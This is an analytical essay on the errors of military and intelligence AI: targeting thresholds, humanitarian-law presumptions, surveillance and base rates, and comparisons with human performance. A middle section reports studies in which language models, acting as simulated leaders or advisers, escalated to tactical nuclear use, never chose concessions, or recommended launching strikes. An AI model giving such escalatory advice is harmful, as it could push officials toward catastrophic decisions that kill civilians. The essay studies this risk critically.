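Reversibility explains much of this gap. Soldiers can often look for the fighter again tomorrow, but they can't undo a civilian's death. On the ship, the false negative is the irreversible error.

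The gun needs a higher threshold near a busy air route, where the unknown object could be an airliner. If shooting one down is as bad as losing the ship, both errors are weighted 99 and the threshold rises to 0.5. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, also distinguishes these errors. In its ship-defence scenario, an incoming hostile attack and an attack on non-hostiles are separate hazards, each with its own diagram of how problems with training data could lead to it.

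An accurate system can still have a low *p*, the probability that a person it flags is a fighter. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 people in a city are fighters, and a tool flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of everyone else. It flags 90 fighters and 999 other people, so *p* is about 8%.

The formula can also be used to infer how an attacker weighs the two errors. Someone who attacks at probability *p* is treating a false positive as at most *p* / (1 − *p*) times as bad as a false negative. Küsters and Conradie cite Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University for an estimate that only around 90% of the targets AI identified in Gaza were legitimate. If officers attacked everything on such a list without further checks, they would be treating a wrongful attack as at most nine times as bad as a missed target. Since 90% is an average, that limit would be lower for the weakest cases on the list.

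### Doubt about who is a civilian

The formula treats all harms as interchangeable, so enough military value can always outweigh the risk of killing a civilian. Suppose the suspect might be an important bomb-maker, and the weight given to missing him rises from 1 to 36. With C_FP still at 9, the threshold falls to 9 / 45 = 0.2. By the formula, killing him would then be the better choice even if he were nearly four times as likely to be a civilian as a bomb-maker.

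Under international humanitarian law, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian" (Article 50 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions). Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. A target's value does not weaken either presumption. Commanders weigh military advantage when they judge proportionality, which concerns incidental harm from an attack on a lawful target.

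Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers its presumption. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared that it understood the presumption about persons to apply only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. A software developer cannot turn "substantial doubt" into a percentage without making a legal judgement.

The calculation can still raise the certainty required for an attack above the legal minimum, but it can never lower it below that minimum. It is also useful for decisions that don't involve an attack, such as whether to send a drone for a second look. If missing a rocket launcher is 19 times as bad as wasting a flight, a 5% chance that a launcher is there is enough to justify sending the drone. A second look is often the best choice before a strike on a person too, but the calculation for a strike leaves it out because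 it compares only attacking with holding back.

A missile has nobody on board, so the presumption does not stop a crew from shooting at one on slight evidence. The crew must still do what it can in the time available to rule out a civilian aircraft.

### False warnings and escalation

Some errors cause most of their damage by provoking another state's response. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches.

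The threshold formula gives little guidance on whether to retaliate after a nuclear warning. Retaliating against a false warning starts a nuclear war, while ignoring a real one may mean losing the country's weapons before it can use them. If the harm from each error is set at 1,000, the threshold is 0.5, but nobody knows the two harms well enough to defend that number. If the state has submarines that would survive a first strike, it can wait and respond later. The harm from not acting at once might then fall to 10, which would raise the threshold to 0.99. More time to decide can therefore reduce the danger even if the sensors are no better.

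Less dramatic errors can escalate. Suppose one side's software mistakes an exercise for preparations to attack, and that side puts its forces on alert. The other side sees a real alert and responds with its own. Even if someone then corrects the original mistake, each side now has real evidence of the other's hostility.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Language models could still influence the assessments and options that reach those humans. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI's most important effect on nuclear strategy will be on how people think about escalation and risk.

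### Simulated crises with language models

Two studies from 2024 set the pattern for this research. In one of them, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of a model run eight fictional countries for 14 turns. Each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. All five models tested showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

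*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts, who worked in 48 teams on a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The models simulated similar teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The simulated teams were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, so they were not more aggressive in every respect. Whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which suggests that the models were poor stand-ins for particular people.

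Payne (2026) tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against forces in the field, appeared in 95% of games, and threats of strategic nuclear attack appeared in 76%.

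*King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026), a press release from Payne's university, describes the 95% as threats rather than use. The paper gives 95% for tactical use as well as for nuclear signalling by both sides.

The results depend heavily on the game's rules, under which the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained ground. Each nuclear-level action also had a 5–15% chance of an "accident" that moved it one to three steps up the escalation ladder, never down. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2.

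A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the study's totals count these accidents as if the models had chosen them. It adds that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear strikes or worse in at most 11% of its actions. That is compatible with the 95% figure, because games averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 10% chance of nuclear use, 96% of games would include nuclear use at least once.

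Payne also found that, even when losing, no model ever chose any of the eight options that involved concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and accidents do not explain this result.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used a much simpler test. A model advises a nuclear power in the last round of a board game against an opponent that cannot retaliate, so launching always wins. The prompt doesn't mention civilians or ethics. When its side was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none of the 30 runs in Japanese. With the English prompt, telling it to write its analysis in English raised the rate to 93%, while telling it to write its analysis in Japanese gave 37%. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language.

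The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues is the largest of the 2026 studies. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models answered every version of every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The two nuclear options together made up 8% of ERNIE's answers, the lowest share, and 23% of GLM's, the highest. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and no model recommended using nuclear force in 2% or more of its answers.

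The advice was often unstable. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The advice also varied by country. Averaged across the models, the share of nuclear options was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

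Staff can detect unstable advice by asking the same question again. Consistently bad advice is harder to detect, because a model that gives the same bad recommendation five times looks reliable. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

### Does simulated play predict real advice?

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, and its results depended heavily on the set-up.

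| Study | Situation | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Game without a deadline | Tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games |
| Payne | Game with a deadline | Tactical nuclear use in every game |
| Touchent | Final move against an opponent that cannot retaliate | Launch in 93–100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |

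The measures differ because a game contains many decisions and a benchmark question contains only one. Even allowing for that, no single figure in this table gives the chance that the model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to calling such experiments wargames. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, and that games between models provide data only about models. Rautenbach, in *Play to prevent*, likewise says wargames produce more realistic data than surveys because human players have to live with the consequences of their choices. Panda and Reddie also find it unsurprising that models escalate. The public literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter others, while officials'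 private doubts rarely reach the training data.

This is a strong objection to using the simulations to predict how human leaders would behave, but a weaker one to using them to examine an AI adviser, where the model's own behaviour is what matters. Payne makes a similar distinction in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he says, but models already advise human strategists.

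Even as tests of an adviser, the simulations are incomplete. A real adviser could suggest a private message to the other side, consult allies or ask for more information, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed options exclude all of these. A deployed system would also have its own instructions and documents, which could change its answers, and a human could reject its advice. Küsters and Conradie accept that it is debatable how far the simulations apply to real operations, but the evidence supports their limited conclusion that general-purpose models do not automatically become restrained when the stakes are high.

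A more direct test would present the same crisis to several groups of officers, give only some groups a model's advice, and compare their decisions. Jensen and colleagues recommend studying whether model tendencies change decisions in more realistic settings, and collecting expert answers to their scenarios as a baseline. Without such evidence, nobody has a defensible estimate of how often a model's advice would push a government towards using nuclear weapons. A ministry therefore cannot justify light rules for such a tool by saying that a harmful error is unlikely.

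## The people affected, in war and in intelligence work

How bad an error is depends partly on whom it reaches. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues divide this into exposure and vulnerability, terms taken from climate research. Exposure is who and what lies within reach of a hazard, and vulnerability is whatever makes them likely to suffer when it reaches them.

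Suppose a targeting error destroys an electrical substation and 10,000 people lose power for two days. Most lose the food in their fridges, but 15 rely on breathing machines at home and may die. A planner who counted only the people affected would see a widespread nuisance, and the average harm per person would barely reflect the danger to those 15. Exposure and vulnerability also call for different precautions. Choosing a target that supplies fewer homes reduces exposure, while warning a hospital in time to collect the 15 patients reduces vulnerability.

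Blanchard and colleagues list several vulnerable groups, including people who depend on medical devices, civilians who cannot afford to leave a conflict area, and soldiers who have too little training or trust the weapon too much. Harm can extend well beyond the people near an explosion. Blanchard and colleagues cite studies of remote warfare in places such as Afghanistan and Pakistan that link the constant threat from drones to children leaving school and to more miscarriages.

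### Who can learn of an error, and what they can do about it

The people these uses of AI can affect fall into six groups, which differ in their legal protection and in how likely they are to find out that something went wrong.

| Group | Protection in law | Can the person learn of the error? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own personnel | Mostly domestic military and safety rules | Often, through an accident inquiry | Pensions and compensation schemes, seldom a lawsuit |
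| Enemy combatants | Protection once they surrender, are captured or are too badly wounded to fight | Seldom | Very little in practice |
| Civilians near an attack | Distinction, proportionality and precautions | They know about the attack, but rarely about the software | Sometimes a voluntary payment |
| People under surveillance | Privacy law, which varies by country | Usually not | A complaint to a court or tribunal |
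| A state's own citizens | The constitution and domestic statutes | Sometimes, for example if prosecutors use the material | Domestic courts |
| Foreigners | Some human rights law, plus the rules a state sets for itself | Hardly ever | Special complaint routes, where they exist |

The groups overlap. A foreigner under surveillance may also live next door to a military target. That person has the protections of both groups but probably little chance of using either.

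A force's own personnel get little help from the law of war, which mainly protects people on the other side. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *Feres v. United States* also stops service members from suing the government for most injuries connected with their service. Their one advantage is that when a gun shoots down a friendly aircraft, the force wants to know why and can examine the wreckage and the computer logs.

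Enemy fighters are lawful targets, so mistaking one for another usually breaks no rule. The legally important error is failing to notice that someone has stopped fighting. Image software that recognises uniforms and rifles but not raised hands would make this error repeatedly.

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol requires effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. Article 91 makes a state that violates the protocol liable to pay compensation, but governments normally make such claims against each other. Armed forces sometimes pay bereaved families without admitting fault. Such a family knows that a bomb hit its house, but may never learn that a model had labelled the lorry outside as a rocket launcher, and so may be unable to point out that the lorry belonged to a cousin.

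People under surveillance often don't know they are being watched. In Britain, anyone who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, but if the complaint fails, the tribunal does not reveal whether an agency was watching them. There is good reason for this secrecy, since a real suspect could otherwise complain just to find out. But it also excludes the person best placed to correct an error, so any correction depends on the agency's own checks.

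### How intelligence tools do harm without force

Bulk filtering exposes the most people. A filter searches a large store of communications or records and passes a small part to analysts. Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) distinguish targeted intrusion, on people of intelligence interest, from collateral intrusion, on everyone else whose data the agency handles. Their report, *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, comes from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at Britain's Alan Turing Institute.

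Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each one. Newsmax's *Trump Urges Extending Foreign Surveillance Program Despite Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that the programme had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025, up from almost 292,000 in 2024. These figures describe collection, not AI use, but people or software must sort the material. They also leave out the people who write to the targets. If each target corresponded with 20 others, the collected material would include messages from up to 7 million more people.

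People disagree about whether a machine intrudes on people when it scans their messages and then discards them. One government lawyer told Janjeva and colleagues it matters that no human is aware of the material at that stage. A law enforcement lawyer suggested the stricter test that a computer shouldn't do anything a human shouldn't do. The opposing view is that collecting, storing and processing the data is the intrusion, whether a person or a machine does it.

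In *Bridges*, a 2020 case about live facial recognition by South Wales Police, the English Court of Appeal accepted that the effect on Mr Bridges's privacy was negligible. It added that an effect of little weight doesn't become weightier because other people also experience it, and that the balance "is not a question of simple multiplication". Bridges won on other grounds. Critics reply that such systems place whole populations under surveillance, so harms that look trivial individually can add up. The court was deciding one man's complaint, but a ministry that classifies a use has to consider everyone the system scans, so the number of people is relevant to the classification even if each of them would lose in court.

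Identity matching uses names, faces, phone numbers and other data to decide whether two records refer to the same person. A false match attaches someone else's record to an innocent person. In December 2003, Macedonian border officers detained Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen whose name resembled that of a suspected al-Qaeda associate. The CIA then held him in Afghanistan for about four months. American courts dismissed his lawsuit to protect state secrets, and the European Court of Human Rights did not order Macedonia to pay him €60,000 until 2012. People made this mistake without AI, but software that compares millions of names could produce many more near-matches for officials to misread.

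One clerical error on a watchlist can harm a person for years. In 2004 an FBI agent misread the instructions on a form and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the no-fly list. Police detained her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. She flew home the next day, and the government then revoked her visa. The agent learned of his mistake only in 2013, when her lawyers questioned him, and a court ordered the government to correct its records in 2014. An algorithm that adds names can make the same kind of error, with no agent for lawyers to question. Correcting a list is also harder when other agencies hold copies of it.

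Summaries for analysts can harm people who don't appear in the data. Suppose a language model summarises 300 intercepted messages from a port and reports that officials discussed a shipment of missile parts, when one official was actually denying a rumour about such a shipment. If a minister reads the summary and imposes sanctions on the port, dockers lose their jobs without knowing why. Intercepted material can also reach a head of government. Michigan Public (2026) reports that, according to the US government, more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 collection.

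### Finding 100 people in a million

A risk score rates individuals by how closely their data resembles that of known suspects. Suppose a service scores one million people, of whom 100 are the ones it wants to find. The tool flags 99% of those 100 and also flags 1% of everyone else:

- correct flags: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- false flags: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Only 99 of the 10,098 people the tool has flagged, or 0.98%, are sought. Its false alarm rate is low, but it screens a huge number of people who are of no interest.

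The tool is still useful. A person picked at random from the population has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being someone the service is looking for, and a flagged person has a 1 in 102 chance. That could be enough to justify looking at a file the service already holds, but it is a very weak reason for doing anything to the person. By the threshold formula for the two kinds of error, acting on a flag alone makes sense only if wrongly acting against someone is less than 1/101 as bad as missing someone the service is looking for. If a missed suspect might bomb a train, the formula could even support detaining all 10,098 flagged people. The law therefore has to set a minimum here, as it does with attacks, by requiring grounds for suspecting the particular person.

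A second check removes most of the false flags if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose it has the same error rates and examines only the people the first check flagged. It keeps 98 of the 99 correct flags and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so nearly half of the remaining 198 people are sought. A third independent check would leave 97 people who are sought and one who is not.

Before any checks, there is one sought person for every 9,999 others. Each independent check multiplies the odds that a flagged person is sought by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, which is 0.99 / 0.01 = 99. This gives odds of about 1 to 101 after the first check, roughly even odds after the second, and 97 to 1 after the third. Each check also misses about one of the people sought.

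A second check that relies on the same phone records will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. If it clears only half of the wrongly flagged people, about 5,000 of them remain flagged alongside the 98 people who are actually sought, who then make up less than 2% of the total. A better second check would use other evidence, such as a linguist's own reading of the messages. At 15 minutes a file, reviewing all 10,098 files would take one analyst over 2,500 hours, which is more than a year's work.

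The starting population matters as much as the tool. If the service scores only 1,000 people whom other evidence already connects to a plot, and all 100 sought people are among them, the tool correctly flags 99 people and wrongly flags 9, so 92% of those flagged are sought. The error rates are the same in both cases, so a ministry cannot classify the use from those rates alone. In practice, it would also have to estimate the rates and the number of people sought, and a service rarely learns whether someone it ignored was dangerous.

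### The CETaS factors

Janjeva and colleagues' main product is a list of questions about whether an automated analysis intrudes on privacy more than it should. The questions supplement a four-part test from English law. A court asks whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a right, whether the measure is rationally connected to that aim, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether the measure strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community. The CETaS questions are grouped under six factors and mostly help with the last two parts of the test.

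| Factor | What the framework asks about | A question for the score on one million people |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Sensitivity, detail and quality of the data for training, testing and analysis, and whether less would do | Does the score need a year of phone records, or would a month be enough? |
| Results | Accuracy, explanations, access to the results, and whether anyone acts on them alone | Does a flag by itself start surveillance? |
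| Human inspection | When people look at results, and whether they can understand them and keep up | Who will read 10,098 files? |
| Tool design | Built-in biases, retraining, and the user's control over thresholds | Can an official raise the score at which the tool flags someone? |
| Data management | Access, security, storage and deletion | When does the service delete what it collected on the 9,999? |
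| Timelines and resources | Urgency and gravity of the harm, and the time and computing power available | Is this a routine review, or does somebody expect an attack tomorrow? |

The framework doesn't produce a verdict or weight the answers. Janjeva and colleagues intend riskier proposals to get more internal scrutiny. Many of the lawyers they interviewed distrusted numerical scores for intrusion, partly because a precise-looking figure could give false confidence. Some factors are naturally numerical, however, and an official who has calculated that 99 flags in 100 are wrong will find it harder to describe the intrusion as minimal.

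A less accurate tool can be acceptable when a case is urgent. Earlier CETaS research found that analysts regard false negatives as the most serious errors and tolerate more false positives when time is short. This tolerance makes sense only up to a point, because a team trying to stop an attack tomorrow also has the least time to chase 9,999 wrong leads.

The list also covers whether the tool feeds its results automatically into another system, and whether those results might lead an agency to collect more data. Suppose a filter picks out messages, a matching tool links them to names, and a scoring tool ranks the names. Each tool might pass its own assessment while the three together put someone under surveillance. Janjeva and colleagues recommend monitoring this cumulative intrusion, starting with a count of the automated systems in use and a map of how they feed into each other.

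The evidence behind the framework is limited. It comes from legal research and from interviews and focus groups with 14 people who worked in government agencies or law enforcement, or were lawyers outside government. These participants know how surveillance works, but their priorities may differ from those of the people it affects. The participants rarely or never mentioned that intrusion grows with the number of people covered, although the framework includes this factor. The omission matters because, as Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns* points out, AI could let investigations cover far more people than was possible before.

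*UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing* (Powell, Oswald and Janjeva, 2025), a later CETaS study, reports the public's views instead, drawn from a citizens' panel and a survey of more than 3,000 British adults. It found strong overall support for national security data processing. It also found that people know little about what the agencies do, so their support may not extend to every tool an agency would like to use.

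### Should citizens and foreigners count differently?

American surveillance law has treated foreigners abroad differently from other targets. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally requires the government to show a court probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent, but Section 702 made an exception for foreigners abroad. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court authorisations remain valid until they expire, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Congress was still arguing over renewal in November.

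Much of that argument concerns Americans whose messages are stored because they contacted a target. Agencies reported 7,724 searches in 2025 using terms likely to identify an American. A critic quoted by Newsmax says the total is incomplete because agencies such as the FBI have found ways to search without reporting it. Reformers want a court to approve such searches, in line with the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, replies in KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) that agencies shouldn't need a separate warrant for information they have already collected lawfully.

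The boundary between the groups is disputed. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum on AI in national security replaced a 2024 memorandum whose framework listed high-impact uses. The new memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that these protections also cover noncitizens who count as "US persons". In surveillance law, that category includes permanent residents.

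One argument for treating citizens differently is that their own government has more power over them. It can prosecute them, and a government that spies on its domestic opponents can damage the elections that are supposed to control it. Foreign intelligence also depends on watching people without their knowledge, and getting individual court orders for 350,000 targets would be a huge burden. Uren (2026), in *Supreme Court Undermines Section 702*, writes that an American intelligence professional would find it ridiculous to give targets a judicial right of appeal.

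But a wrong flag harms a foreigner as much as a citizen. Foreigners are also more vulnerable, because they cannot vote out the government that watches them and have fewer ways to complain. If a rule protected only citizens, friendly services could get around it by watching each other's populations and exchanging the results. Software may also have to guess nationality from a phone number or a language, and a wrong guess could remove someone's protection. Under the rules of war on attacks, a commander judging proportionality cannot give a civilian's death less weight because of their nationality.

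The United States has already accepted part of this argument. President Biden's 2022 Executive Order 14086 established privacy safeguards for everyone, regardless of nationality. It also lets people from approved countries complain through an authority in their own country. An official in the office of the Director of National Intelligence investigates the complaint, and the Data Protection Review Court can review the decision. The court's rulings bind the agencies, but Uren notes that, because of secrecy, the complainant is unlikely to get a substantive reply.

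This route opened in July 2023 and had received one qualifying complaint by November 2025, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews how the system works (PCLOB, 2025). We can infer almost nothing from this about how often agencies make mistakes, because so few people could know they have grounds to complain.

The independence of the review court is also in dispute. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged it, but an EU court rejected his challenge in September 2025 and the case is now before the EU's highest court, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). In June 2026 the US Supreme Court upheld President Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, a supposedly independent regulator. The Austrian campaigner Max Schrems says this leaves no executive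 body in the United States truly independent. An analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the complaint system survives the ruling. Uren adds that the oversight board lost its quorum when Trump dismissed three of its members in January 2025.

For classification, it helps to separate the size of a harm from the procedure that applies to it. Nationality can be a reasonable basis for deciding which court or official must approve a search, but not for recording the harm to a foreigner as smaller. The likely consequences do differ, because a state can arrest a citizen at home but normally cannot refuse them entry, while it can turn a foreigner away at the border or, in a war, put them on a target list. A ministry that records those consequences directly does not need to adjust separately for nationality.

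## Comparison with doing the task without AI

A ministry that knows whom an AI's errors would harm still has to compare the AI with the alternative to tell whether those people would be safer without it. An image-recognition tool that mislabels 5% of vehicles would be an improvement if the analysts who did the job before mislabelled 10%, but worse if an older program mislabelled 2%. If nobody examined the vehicles before, the ministry has to compare the tool's mistakes with the consequences of not examining them, such as a convoy driving into an ambush.

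Philosophers disagree about how reliably a weapon must avoid harming civilians. *AI and Autonomy in War* (Lewis, 2018), a report for the American research organisation CNA, contrasts two standards. Robert Sparrow argues that a weapon should tell civilians from fighters perfectly, while Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller ask only that it pose less risk to civilians than a human soldier would. Lewis finds perfection unrealistic, because soldiers in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen killed civilians by mistake. The second standard is still demanding, because saving money or soldiers' lives would not justify putting local people at greater risk, and applying it requires an estimate of the risk human soldiers pose.

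### The data each comparison needs

| Alternative | What to measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| People | Error rates of trained staff on the same cases, with realistic time and evidence | Somebody has to establish the right answer in each case |
| Conventional software | Results of both programs on the same recorded inputs | The force may not have kept the inputs |
| Not doing the task | Losses at similar places or times where nobody did it | Those places may differ in other ways |

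Military baselines are scarce partly because, as Lewis notes, armed forces often generate data without recording it or keeping it for long. Some of the data they keep is in formats that are hard to analyse, such as PowerPoint slides. After a strike, there may be no visit to the site to find out who died. Testers also need about 430 checked decisions by people and another 430 by the tool to tell a 10% error rate from a 5% one. Even then, they have a one in five chance of missing the difference.

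*Redefining Human Control* (CNA, 2018) reports that human misidentification caused about half of all civilian casualties from US action in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers in Kunar province who had been attacked every day for a week thought they saw fighters digging and moving rocks on a ridge. The people they saw were girls cutting grass with sickles, and the attack on them killed one and wounded four. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, friendly fire accounted for 19 of 109 US casualties.

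These figures show that people make terrible mistakes, but not how often, because they are shares of casualties. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of people whom soldiers identified correctly, including those they watched and left alone.

Armed forces can produce a better baseline when they want one. A study of Afghanistan found that the rate of civilian casualty incidents was ten times higher for drones than for manned aircraft. CNA cautions that this result is specific to that period and setting. The result surprised many people because the drones had good cameras and weapons designed to limit collateral damage. The study attributed it to a complex command structure and poor sharing of information. Comparing only the cameras would have favoured the drones, which is a good reason to compare whole procedures.

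Performance without AI can also improve. After an incident at Bala Balouk in 2009 killed at least 26 civilians, General Stanley McChrystal changed how the international force in Afghanistan planned operations. Planners studied normal civilian activity beforehand and placed snipers early, so that troops would need artillery and bombs less often. Civilian casualties caused by the force fell, with no apparent harm to its missions. A ministry that compares a new tool with a badly run office may credit the tool with gains that better procedures would also have brought.

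### When a more accurate tool causes more errors

A tool that lowers the error rate can still lead to more errors if analysts use it to nominate enough additional targets. This can happen with a much smaller increase than the tenfold one in the earlier example of a targeting office. If analysts nominate 100 targets a month and get 10% wrong, they make 10 errors. If a tool lets them nominate 300 and they get 5% wrong, they make 15.

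The break-even point is the old number of decisions multiplied by the old error rate and divided by the new one, which here is 100 × 10% / 5% = 200. Above 200 nominations a month, the tool makes more errors than the analysts did. A ministry could avoid the extra errors by capping the number of nominations. At 100 a month, the tool would make 5 errors, compared with the analysts' 10.

The tool also raises the number of correct decisions from 90 to 285, which may outweigh the five additional wrong ones. If *b* is the benefit of a correct decision and *h* the harm of a wrong one, the net benefit is 90*b* − 10*h* without the tool and 285*b* − 15*h* with it. The tool does better when 195*b* is greater than 5*h*, which means the harm of a wrong decision is less than 39 times the benefit of a correct one.

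A translation tool could easily improve on doing the task without AI. If it handles recordings that nobody would otherwise hear, each correct translation adds information, and a linguist can recheck the doubtful ones before anyone acts on them. AI that prompts extra maintenance inspections is similar.

Extra attacks are harder to count as a benefit. Analysts who work by hand usually start with the most important targets, so the additional 200 will probably matter less than the first 100. If the extra attacks serve no military purpose, they add errors without any benefit. They could be a benefit if they replaced something worse, such as shelling a whole district. But the formula also weighs a military gain against the deaths of civilians who don't share in it, which Simpson and Müller's standard would not allow.

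### Missile defence and promotion boards

Suppose a missile flying low over the sea at 700 metres a second comes over the horizon 28 kilometres from a warship. It will reach the ship in 40 seconds, and a gun with a range of 2 kilometres will have less than three seconds to hit it. No gunner could do this reliably by hand. CNA gives supersonic sea-skimming missiles as an example of a threat against which automatic identification improves the defence, because there is so little time to respond.

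The need to fire faster than a person can is a strong argument for automation, but not necessarily for AI. Guns like the Phalanx already fire automatically using conventional software, so a ministry should compare a machine-learning version with the existing program, not with a human gunner who could never have fired in time. The argument also applies only to the seconds in which people are too slow. A crew still has time to decide whether to switch the gun on, although air-defence operators make mistakes too.

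Promotions are at the opposite end, since a board of officers has weeks to read the files and decide. An AI tool therefore has to offer better choices, fairer ones or lower costs. Testing whether its choices are better is hard because nobody knows for certain who should have been promoted. If testers score the tool by how often it agrees with past boards, they treat those boards as always right, and the tool can at best copy their decisions, including any prejudice in them. In a better test, experienced officers would compare the tool's choices with a board's without knowing which is which.

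Target nomination also has an established human procedure, in which analysts, officers and lawyers examine the evidence. Whether that procedure is fast enough depends on the target. A rocket launcher may drive away within ten minutes, so the need for speed might justify using AI to nominate it. That reason doesn't apply to an ammunition depot, which will still be there next week.

The US *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which accompanied the now superseded 2024 memorandum, explicitly required agencies to show that the AI was "better suited to accomplish the relevant task as compared to alternative strategies". Agencies could not use the AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. Both requirements applied to high-impact uses and to AI that affects federal personnel, including through promotion decisions.

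The requirement to support the expected benefit was sensible but easy to satisfy, because agencies could use "metrics or qualitative analysis". A well-written argument might be enough, without a measured human error rate. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons came under Directive 3000.09 instead.

### Must a commander use the more accurate tool?

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol requires attackers to take feasible precautions both in checking targets and in choosing the means and methods of attack. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that it understood "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones.

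This duty can count in favour of AI. Lewis writes that if states can show that AI reduces the risk to civilians in certain contexts, one could argue that they must use it there instead of human combatants. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites a similar argument that the duty to take constant care to spare civilians includes efforts to use technology such as AI to give planners more information. A force that left a proven tool in storage and attacked with a less accurate method would need to explain its choice. It is much less clear that a force without the tool would have to buy it.

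The law can also be a reason not to use AI. Lewis warns that using an opaque algorithm for targeting without independent verification may violate international humanitarian law. He bases this on the principle of distinction, but the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets supports the same conclusion. If a commander does not know whether a tool works in a particular town, and a drone is available to take a second look, relying on the tool alone is hard to describe as meeting that duty.

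The two readings are compatible because both depend on evidence of how the tool performs in the conditions of the attack. Good results in open desert might oblige a commander to use the tool there, but would be weak evidence of how it performs in a crowded city. Article 57 also applies to each attack separately, so a force could choose the more accurate tool for all 300 attacks in the earlier example, comply each time, and still make 15 errors a month instead of 10. A risk class has to account for that total, because the law on individual attacks does not.

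### The claim that AI can protect civilians

Defenders of military AI often say that it will reduce civilian harm. The Belfer Center study group, for instance, considers it plausible that AI will reduce misidentification. The most detailed case is by Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, who draw on an analysis of several thousand incidents. They suggest tools that would:

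- warn a crew when additional people appear near a target;
- compare new images with those behind the casualty estimate, and point out changes such as extra cars beside a building;
- notice that the vehicle a drone is following is no longer the one it started with;
- recognise protective symbols such as the red cross.

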